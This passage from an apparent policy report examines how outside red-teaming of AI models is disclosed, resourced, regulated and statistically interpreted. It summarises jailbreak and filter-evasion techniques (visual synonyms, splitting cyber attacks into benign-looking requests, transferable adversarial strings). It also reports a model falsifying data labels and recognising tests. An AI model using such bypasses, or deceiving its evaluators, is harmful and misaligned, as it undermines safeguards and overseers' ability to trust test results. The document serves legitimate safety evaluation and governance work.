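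The case for hiding which chatbot produced which plan is weaker. Hiding this does little to stop an attacker, who already knows that all four produced something usable. It also keeps readers from ranking the companies, but GAO tested each chatbot only once, so a ranking would have meant very little. For a result like this one, readers could learn more from the number of refusals, the number of follow-up prompts and the experts' grade for each part of a plan, none of which would help an attacker much.

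GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, about seven months after it assigned the chatbots to the scenarios. All four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards in the meantime. The delay gave them time to make changes, but it also means the results are for versions many people no longer use.

### What other testers keep back

Most outside testers publish and withhold roughly the same kinds of information as GAO. AISI left the jailbreaks and the names of the two systems out of its comparison. SecureBio published its finding about GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals after OpenAI had fixed them. Gray Swan gave AISI and CAISI every successful attack from its agent contest but published only 95, all against an open model.

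Developers have more control over what their system cards include. Ahmad and colleagues list what a company might disclose about a campaign: which versions people tested and when, the categories of risk, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that affected decisions. A company could publish nearly all of this without giving anyone a working attack. The examples are the weak point because the developer selects them.

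Confidentiality agreements are the main way to control what testers reveal. In 2025 OpenAI ran biology bounties for people it had invited or whose applications it had accepted. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got through all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. The confidentiality agreement covered participants' prompts, the model's answers and any findings. Gray Swan's private arenas also use confidentiality agreements.

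A confidentiality agreement can deter leaks by professionals who want more work, but it can't stop a thief from copying the files or a stranger from finding the same jailbreak independently. Broad agreements also cover findings that are embarrassing rather than dangerous. If a developer ignores a serious flaw, the tester who reported it may be unable to tell anyone else, which adds to the isolation that testers already describe.

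A narrower confidentiality agreement would keep most of the protection. It could bar testers from publishing dangerous content permanently and jailbreaks until an agreed date, but let them say how long they had to test, which kinds of risk they tested and whether the developer acted on their findings.

### Coordinated disclosure and its problems

Coordinated disclosure is long established in computer security. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, which fixes it and agrees with the finder on a date for publication. Many finders also set a deadline, because a company that can delay publication forever has less reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days.

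The routine suits a flaw that is confined to one product and that engineers can remove. It should work even better for a chatbot in one respect, because the model runs on the developer's own servers and a fix reaches every user at once, but it fits badly in other respects.

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, which complicates disclosure. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Researchers had repeatedly asked them where to report flaws that affected several developers. The answer was often several places, each with its own form, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53.

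Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. In March 2025, however, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't judge whether the information reaches the companies that need it. Developers outside the forum are not part of the agreement.

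If one developer fixes a shared flaw in a week and another needs four months, publishing after a week exposes the second developer's users, while waiting four months delays everyone who could learn from the finding. The finding is also more likely to leak as more companies learn of it. Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has already published or is about to, because it affects what they fix first. Only two organisations asked for this on their forms.

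It is also hard to decide when a flaw is fixed. A developer can train a model to refuse a particular attack, or add a filter, but a reworded attack may still get through. GAO concluded in a separate overview of AI misuse that no current generative AI system is immune, even with safeguards. If testers waited for a complete fix, they might never publish. It would be more practical to let the original finder attack the new version for a fixed number of hours, and to consider the flaw fixed if no variant of the attack works.

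Private reporting works even less well for models with public weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A report can improve the next version, but the old one stays vulnerable. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals directly, so a jailbreak that works only on that model gives them little. Publishing an attack on an open model may still do harm, though, because the attack can also work on closed models. In 2023, researchers used open models to compute strings of text that also jailbroke several companies' closed chatbots.

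Some evidence is illegal to hold. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a tester who saves the output or attaches it to a report may commit a crime, even if the aim is to get the model fixed. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this.

Longpre and colleagues have built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, that deals with some of these problems. The reporter fills in one form, and the tool can send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. By default it stores nothing on a server, which reduces the danger of collecting unfixed flaws in one place. The form starts with a question about child abuse material, and the tool directs such cases to the proper authorities. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Even with a better form, developers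 can still fail to act on a report, and researchers still have to decide when to publish.

### Legal protection for researchers

Unlike contracted testers, researchers who find a flaw as ordinary customers usually don't have the developer's permission. In the US, this puts them at particular risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is an anti-hacking law, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. AI Snake Oil's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* notes that security researchers have been targeted under the anti-hacking law, and that Section 1201 hampered their work so much that they sought and won an exemption.

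In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. This policy helps people who look for ordinary software flaws, but Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A researcher who gets a chatbot to write racist abuse may not be doing security research in the usual sense. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue.

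Losing an account is a more immediate worry for researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe companies suspending researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They say fear of suspension leads researchers to choose milder topics, delay publication, or share results only with close contacts. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it can't show how many researchers changed their plans.

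GAO's tests are a small example. One company suspended the covert account, but only after the testing had finished and GAO had its results. A doctoral student who needed the same account to finish a thesis would have had much more to lose.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours for researchers. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. One objection is that attackers would pose as researchers or try to steal accounts that are exempt from suspension. Independent vetting reduces that risk but restores some of the gatekeeping the proposal is meant to avoid. An appeal is safer against such abuse because the company can still suspend an account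 before reviewing the case.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven leading developers it examined offered comprehensive protection for third-party research. Some progress followed in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, so the safe harbour helps only when the company whose system is being tested has signed up.

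In its disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists without notice from the company. Without a firm deadline, researchers could wait indefinitely to publish.

### Secrecy against checking

The best argument for secrecy is that a tester can Publish a withheld jailbreak later but can't take back a published one. Attackers also need only one method that works, while the developer has to block all of them. Test questions that are kept private can also still be useful for the next model.

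The main drawback of withholding a finding is that nobody else can check it. When a company says that outside testers found no serious problem, secrecy can hide weak testing as easily as a dangerous result. Researchers can't repeat the attack, build on it, or find out whether the fix works. Other developers may leave the same flaw unfixed because they don't know about it. The public has to trust the developer, which has a commercial interest in the result and can justify withholding an embarrassing finding by calling it hazardous.

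Secrecy can also draw attention to what it hides. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress information may conclude that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a former spy's memoir that he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A consistent policy would probably reduce this risk. If testers always withhold working attacks, an attacker learns little from any single decision to withhold one.

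Government institutes can partly solve this problem by checking full results without publishing them, as in Gray Swan's arrangement with AISI and CAISI. The public then has to trust the institute instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the institute sells no models and announces its verdict. The arrangement helps the public much less if the institute has stopped publishing, as CAISI has.

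Before sending a private report, testers can also publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters the file. Once the full report is safe to release, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. This would make it hard for either the tester or the developer to misrepresent later what the tester reported and when.

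### Publishing now, after a fix or never

A small calculation shows which facts matter most. It is only an illustration, and every number in it is invented. A tester finds a jailbreak that works on one company's model. Expected harm, in arbitrary units, is

*H* = *t* × *m* + *R* − *B*

Here *t* is the number of months until the fix and *m* is the harm from misuse in each of those months. *R* is the extra harm that publication causes through models nobody can fix, such as open ones. *B* is the harm that publication prevents by helping other developers. If the tester never publishes, *R* and *B* are both zero.

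Suppose that a few attackers have already found the jailbreak and cause 2 units of harm a month. Publishing the method while it still works raises the harm to 20 units a month, but the pressure gets the jailbreak fixed in one month. The fix takes three months after a private report with a deadline, and 12 months after one without. In this example, *R* is 4 and *B* is 8.

| Decision | Harm before the fix | *R* − *B* | Total |
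|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 1 × 20 = 20 | −4 | 16 |
| Publish after the fix | 3 × 2 = 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Never publish | 12 × 2 = 24 | 0 | 24 |

Publishing after the fix is best with these numbers, but modest changes to them would change the answer. If the developer needed more than ten months to act on a private report, publishing now would do less harm. If it would fix the flaw in three months even without a deadline, never publishing would cause only 6 units of harm, and the choice would depend on whether *R* is larger than *B*. If *R* rose above 26, perhaps because the jailbreak also worked on a capable open model, it would be better never to publish.

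A catastrophic risk can outweigh every other term in the sum, even if it is very unlikely. A one-in-10,000 chance of causing a million units of harm adds 100 to *R*. So it can be reasonable to publish a method for making a chatbot swear but withhold one that gets it to help with a pathogen, even if the second has only a tiny chance of reaching someone who could use it. However, nobody knows these probabilities well, so a developer that wants to withhold a finding can always assume a higher one.

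Testers can also announce that a flaw exists without publishing the method, much as GAO did. Suppose the announcement gets the flaw fixed in three months instead of 12, but prompts more people to look for it, raising misuse from 2 units a month to 3. Total misuse is then 9 units, compared with 24 under silence. In the catastrophic case, this is also better than publishing the method at any time. This assumes that the method is hard to rediscover. GAO's investigators needed only common techniques and less than 12 hours per chatbot, so in a case like theirs, keeping the method secret would not delay a determined attacker for long.

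## Release records: which version was tested, for how long and by whom

A developer can publish which version of a model the outside testers examined, and for how long, without helping an attacker. Readers need both details to interpret the results. The version matters because a model can change a great deal between its first outside test and its release.

### Four kinds of access

Ahmad and colleagues describe four kinds of access that a developer can give red-teamers. The earliest is a snapshot without safeguards, which gives testers a first idea of what the model can do, early enough to influence the rest of its training. Testers may underestimate the model's abilities, because a model at this stage is hard to use and often unhelpful. Their results can't show how safe the finished product will be.

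The second kind is a snapshot with some safeguards, such as trained refusals. Testers can try to break the refusals and can see abilities that later training added. The third kind adds protections around the model, such as filters. Before the release of one of OpenAI's DALL-E systems, testers used "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, to get past its defences against sexual images. OpenAI then strengthened the defences.

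The fourth kind is the released product, the only one where testers can examine everything a real attacker would face, including the staff and software that look for suspicious accounts and ban them.

Testing a model early leaves time to change it, but the testers examine a version the public will never use. Testing the released version avoids this, but by then attackers have access to it too. Fixing a problem also creates a new version that the testers haven't seen. OpenAI handled this well when it sent SecureBio the repaired version of GPT-6.2 Astra to test.

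A limited release is another partial solution, because it lets a developer watch real use before attackers get the model. But vetted customers rarely try to break a product, so they won't find everything that attackers would.

The 2024 white paper's list assumes that a model gains safeguards as it nears completion. Developers now also give testers finished or nearly finished models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. Testing the less restricted form gives a far better picture of what the model can do than testing a raw snapshot, but it reveals little about how well the public form's safeguards work.

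### What testers received in September 2026

Anthropic published its card on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. The table shows the access that the two companies disclosed for five outside testing efforts.

| Tester and model | Version | Time | Safeguards | Changed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | "Near-final" | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning | Not stated | Probably a little |
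| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | "Limited", with no number of days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | A snapshot | Not stated | On | Not stated |
| METR, Mythos 5.1 | Final snapshot, by default | 10 business days, with visible reasoning | Fewer than in the public form | No, if the default applies |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | Final snapshot, by default | About 74 hours of testing | On | No, if the default applies |

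Anthropic's "default" is that results come from the final snapshot unless the card specifies otherwise. But Anthropic also writes that outsiders tested different iterations of the model, so this rule may not cover every session. The product also includes the instructions that the public chatbot receives, and Anthropic ran some of its own tests with a "near-final" version of them.

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, enough to run one scenario 10,000 times. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend, because Astra often recognised that it was in a test and the testing period was short. Although a computer can repeat one scenario thousands of times overnight, people need time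 to read the results and think of a better scenario.

AISI measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but ran out of time to complete tests of the model working as an agent. Its access was also incomplete, with up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning missing on long simulated hacking tasks. AISI intends to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests.

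Anthropic gave METR access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also used one source of information that it could not disclose, so readers can't judge how much that source contributed to METR's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 probably can't fully automate long AI research projects.

The significance of the Trajectory Labs findings depends heavily on the developer's interpretation. The testers sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that in one case the model had only found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, testers had split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational. Four of these ended in a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker AI model. Anthropic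 expects weaker models could do about as well alone.

This reading may be fair, and Anthropic gives unusually full reasons for it. Another reviewer might count those four cases as failures, since an attacker can also use two models. Outsiders can't settle the question without the transcripts, which would be risky to publish.

Developers also choose whom to invite and which results to include. Readers can't learn from a system card how many testers asked for access and didn't get it, or what a tester would have found with another month. They also can't tell whether a detail marked "not stated" was left out because it was embarrassing or because nobody thought to write it down. Some omissions work against the companies' own interests, and OpenAI did include Apollo's warning about its results.

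Release records can also contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Outsiders would have had trouble spotting such an error from the card alone. Developers could make these records much more useful by listing each tester's dates, the exact snapshot and safeguards they tested, and what changed afterwards.

### How long testers get

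In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model released that month, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that OpenAI allowed six months for that model, and that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. It also rejected the complaint that testers had examined earlier snapshots of its models, saying these were basically identical to the versions it released.

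METR had about three weeks to test o3, which it described as a relatively short time, and said it had used only simple software to let the model act as an agent. It expected that with more effort it could get o3 to perform better, so its scores were closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the model could do.

Both problems remained in 2026. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, fewer than it had for o3, and Apollo had three days with Astra. OpenAI's campaign for GPT-4o in 2024 lasted nearly four months, but its testers worked in phases on changing versions, so the total is a poor guide to how long any one person had.

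Days are also a crude measure of effort. A team that can see the model's reasoning and get answers from the developer's staff may learn more in two weeks than a team without that access learns in four. The time needed also depends on what testers are looking for. AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in the better defended of two earlier systems, so Trajectory Labs' failure to find one in 74 hours is decent evidence that Fable 5.1 is hard to break. The comparison is indirect, because AISI was testing biological safeguards and Trajectory Labs was testing cyber ones. Strange behaviour that appears only in long or unusual tasks probably takes longer to find, since testers don't know what to look for.

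### The developer interface and the product

Outsiders often test a model through its API, which lets software send it requests automatically. This makes it easy to run thousands of prompts, but it can bypass parts of the consumer product, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before a conversation starts. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using the consumer product for tests that should resemble ordinary use.

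Anthropic measured the difference by sending harmful requests in seven languages through both routes.

| Model | Harmless responses, API without a system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Fable 5.1 gave an undesirable response to about 5.3% of the requests through the API and 0.5% on the website. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 through the API but less safe on the website.

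Neither column describes the whole product, because Anthropic switched off some other protections, including real-time monitoring. It also graded strictly, and many of the responses it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included practical details. The API result is still important because many businesses build products on the API and write their own instructions, which may be worse than Anthropic's.

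Even after a product is released, it can be unclear whether a test covered the version the public uses. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) described a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Claude did worst, with about one wrong answer in three. Anthropic responded that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

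If the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. This is consistent with Anthropic's figures on harmful requests, because a system prompt can include instructions to be careful with questions about drugs but may do little to correct an outdated voting deadline. The nonprofit could have avoided most of the argument by asking every question through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both sets of results.

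### AISI's access in autumn 2026

AISI has no legal right to test a company's unreleased models. Leading developers allow it voluntarily, so a developer can end the testing at any time. The developer's own government can also end it if the company cooperates.

The US government was building its own review system in 2026. By May it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an executive order promising a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. Later that month, OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports, even though the White House was already asking the company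 to stagger a release.

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 included AISI's cyber results. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra that same week.

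On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US had tested them. The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request the next day. It reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly notes that the companies had released these models on 22 September, so AISI could still test the public versions like any other customer, but too late to influence them before release.

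A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of Astra three weeks earlier, unless the US had already finished its own. The US request may not be the only reason AISI did not test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had paused some external cyber tests after the summer's incidents, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had also suspended its riskiest cyber tests until October, so it might have tested the model less than usual even without the request.

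On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. The Telegraph's report is therefore the only direct evidence of the reversal, but it is consistent with AISI's later work. AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards turned off, which would have been very difficult without OpenAI's help.

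The order in which governments test models would matter less if they all published their findings. CAISI no longer does, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if CAISI's technical work is excellent, the public would have to trust an administration that has a political interest in the results, so a second institute that answers to another government is a useful check.

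### What the rules require

US officials discussed a review of AI models with technology leaders in August that would cover only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). This limit is odd because developers can't recall open models after releasing them.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework setting out how they manage catastrophic risks, and to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing those risks. It doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

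One study scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and most companies got close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks, which is a main purpose of open-ended red-teaming. Companies often write that they "may consider" an action or will take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to prove that they broke a promise. A low score doesn't show that a company tests badly, because the company may do more than it has promised.

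The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories commit to testing models that could pose systemic risks themselves and also having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already had it, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time for most of these risks. METR had half that with Mythos 5.1, and Apollo had three days with Astra. Neither case proves a breach, because a company can rely on several evaluations and the 20 days are only an example.

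After release, the Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators for good-faith testing or for publishing their findings. This would give researchers much of the protection that Longpre and colleagues asked for, but only if the company accepts them as evaluators. The Code doesn't entitle any particular institute to access, so a company could comply without involving AISI.

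The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is much weaker. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Because the testing promise applies only "where appropriate", Anthropic could probably withhold another model from AISI without breaking it.

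## Statistics: what a limited test can say about mass use

Even outside testers who get the final version of a model and weeks to test it will send it far fewer requests than the public will. If they find nothing wrong, they can use simple statistics to calculate how often the model might still fail. The calculation works only if their requests resemble the ones users will send, and in red-teaming they usually don't.

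### The rule of three

Suppose that every conversation has the same probability *p* of failure, and that the result of one conversation tells you nothing about the next. The chance that a conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails on average once in 10,000 conversations, a tester who holds 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of seeing a failure. More than a third of such tests would find no failures.

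After a clean test, one can ask how high *p* could plausibly be. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small,

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which became known through medicine, where a surgeon may want to know how safe an operation is if no patient has died yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

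If testers find no failures in 10,000 conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A billion conversations could then contain up to 300,000 failures. Testers would need three billion conversations without a failure to lower the limit to one in a billion.

The limit is a pessimistic value, so it makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such limits can cause problems when people use them in later calculations, and recommends combining the result with existing knowledge of similar cases. The estimate then depends on what was assumed before the test. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, the average estimate after 10,000 clean conversations is about 100,000 failures in a billion conversations. Another standard starting assumption gives about 50,000. Someone with good evidence from earlier models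 could reasonably estimate a much lower rate.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a flawed model would pass a test with no failures. The smallest test in the table has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 10,000 prompts | Passes 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
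| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | Almost never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur argues that critics of safety tests go too far when they dismiss clean results altogether. A model that fails once in 200 prompts is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails once in 100, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. But a model that fails once in 2,000 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails once in 1,000. A test of ordinary size can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, including the catastrophic ones developers most want to rule out.

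### What counts as one trial

Test prompts are rarely independent. Developers often write them from a limited number of templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose 10,000 prompts come from 400 templates, with 25 prompts each and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 2,900 independent prompts. The limit rises from 300,000 failures in a billion to about a million. Kaur calls using the smaller number of prompts a rough approximation, but this kind of correlation certainly raises the limit.

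When Apollo Research ran a single scenario 10,000 times on GPT-6 Astra, it got a precise failure rate for that scenario and almost no information about others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar difficulties in developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted challenges, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can be used directly as *n* in the rule of three. The paper's audit deliberately selected reports with very low counts, so it can't show how common the problem is.

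Even when a developer publishes a count of harmful results, it may not be the most useful one. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, which produced a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. That figure would be more useful because it would show how often a user sending these prompts could expect a harmful response.

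Human red-teaming is even further from independent trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has made one attempt with 100 steps. Kaur would count the whole campaign as a single trial, and would count a second only if someone else started from scratch.

One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail to break an acceptable model as an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence about whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The 90% and 10% are invented, however, and a real team would have to measure its own rates by attacking models whose weaknesses are already known.

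A developer could give testers a weakened model without telling them, to see whether they break it. This would help show whether a failure to break the real model reflects strong safeguards or weak testing, unless the real model behaves differently because it detects the test. Kaur says laboratories routinely have models suitable for this check but almost never report the results.

### Testers are not a sample of users

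Gray Swan's contestants broke a model with 2.8% of their messages in November 2026. This rate describes what happens when people try to break models for money. It does not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because hardly any ordinary users plant hidden instructions in web pages.

The contest measured how often attacks succeeded (2.8%), but not how common attacks are in mass use. If one conversation in 100,000 were a deliberate attack, and real attackers succeeded as often as the contestants did, a billion conversations would contain 10,000 attacks, of which 280 would succeed. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, 28,000 would succeed. Real attackers may also be much better or worse than contestants. This rough calculation leaves out harm to people who weren't attacking anything, such as someone in distress who gets dangerous advice.

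A clean result is limited in the same way. It sets an upper limit on the failure rate for requests like those the testers sent, but not on the rate among users unless some assumption connects the test to real use. For example, a model might fail only in a language that no tester speaks. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is to be expected, since the test prompts were designed as attacks. They may resemble real attacks much better, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

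A success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, so one team could correctly report 1% and another 63% for the same attack on the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens comparing such rates to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. It says that before comparing two attack success rates, researchers should check that both use the same kinds of attack, the same definition of success and the same way of combining attempts. They should also check that the person or AI judging the answers applies that definition accurately.

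Automated red-teaming usually makes the sampling problem worse, because it searches for prompts that cause failures and then concentrates on similar ones. This is a good way to find failures, but it gives little evidence of how often they would otherwise occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to track how rare the prompts are as the search proceeds. The method takes a random set of prompts, keeps the worst share, generates more that are at least as bad, and repeats. If each of six stages keeps the worst tenth, multiplying the six fractions gives a probability of one in a million for prompts as bad as those that remain.

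Eshra and colleagues used this to find prompts that make models produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 test queries. But the probability refers to prompts the method builds from the vocabulary of another language model. They say it doesn't estimate how often users would see the behaviour. It is more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

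Two tests of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" show how these problems affect a real result. The classifiers are filters that check what a user sends and what the model writes, and stop the answer if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty in which invited outsiders attacked an early version. Anthropic's web page of the same title (2025) also reports on a public demonstration held soon afterwards.

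| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| People | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated time | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the border |
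| Payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The bounty cost so much without producing a universal jailbreak because it paid for partial successes. The best single report contained fully detailed answers to five of the ten questions. The demonstration's $55,000 went to the four entrants who got detailed answers to all eight of its questions, although Anthropic judged that only one of them had a universal method.

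By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak means that testers like these would find one at most about once every 1,000 hours. The 3,000 hours is a cautious figure. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate was 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417), which would lower the limit to about once every 1,570 hours.

In the demonstration, people found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. That rate is well within either limit, so the results don't contradict each other. Even if both groups had attacked the same system and found universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's rate, a 4,720-hour test would have found none about 28% of the time.

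Counting only complete successes suggests that the demonstration was easier to beat than the bounty. Four entrants in the demonstration cleared every question, while nobody in the bounty submitted a report that answered every question, even at half the detail of an unprotected model. If the two systems had been equally hard to beat, the chance of all four successes falling in the demonstration would be only about 4%. But that calculation uses 3,700 hours for the demonstration, which excludes people who never passed a question. Anthropic estimates that all 13,960 visitors together spent more than 10,000 hours, and using that figure raises the chance to about 21%.

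Hours are also an unreliable measure of testing effort, because a skilled attacker does more in an hour than a curious visitor, and people learn as they go. In the demonstration, nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. If we count people instead, zero successes among 183 active testers is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% per person. The demonstration's four successes among 339 people give a rate of 1.2%, so the difference could easily be luck on this measure too.

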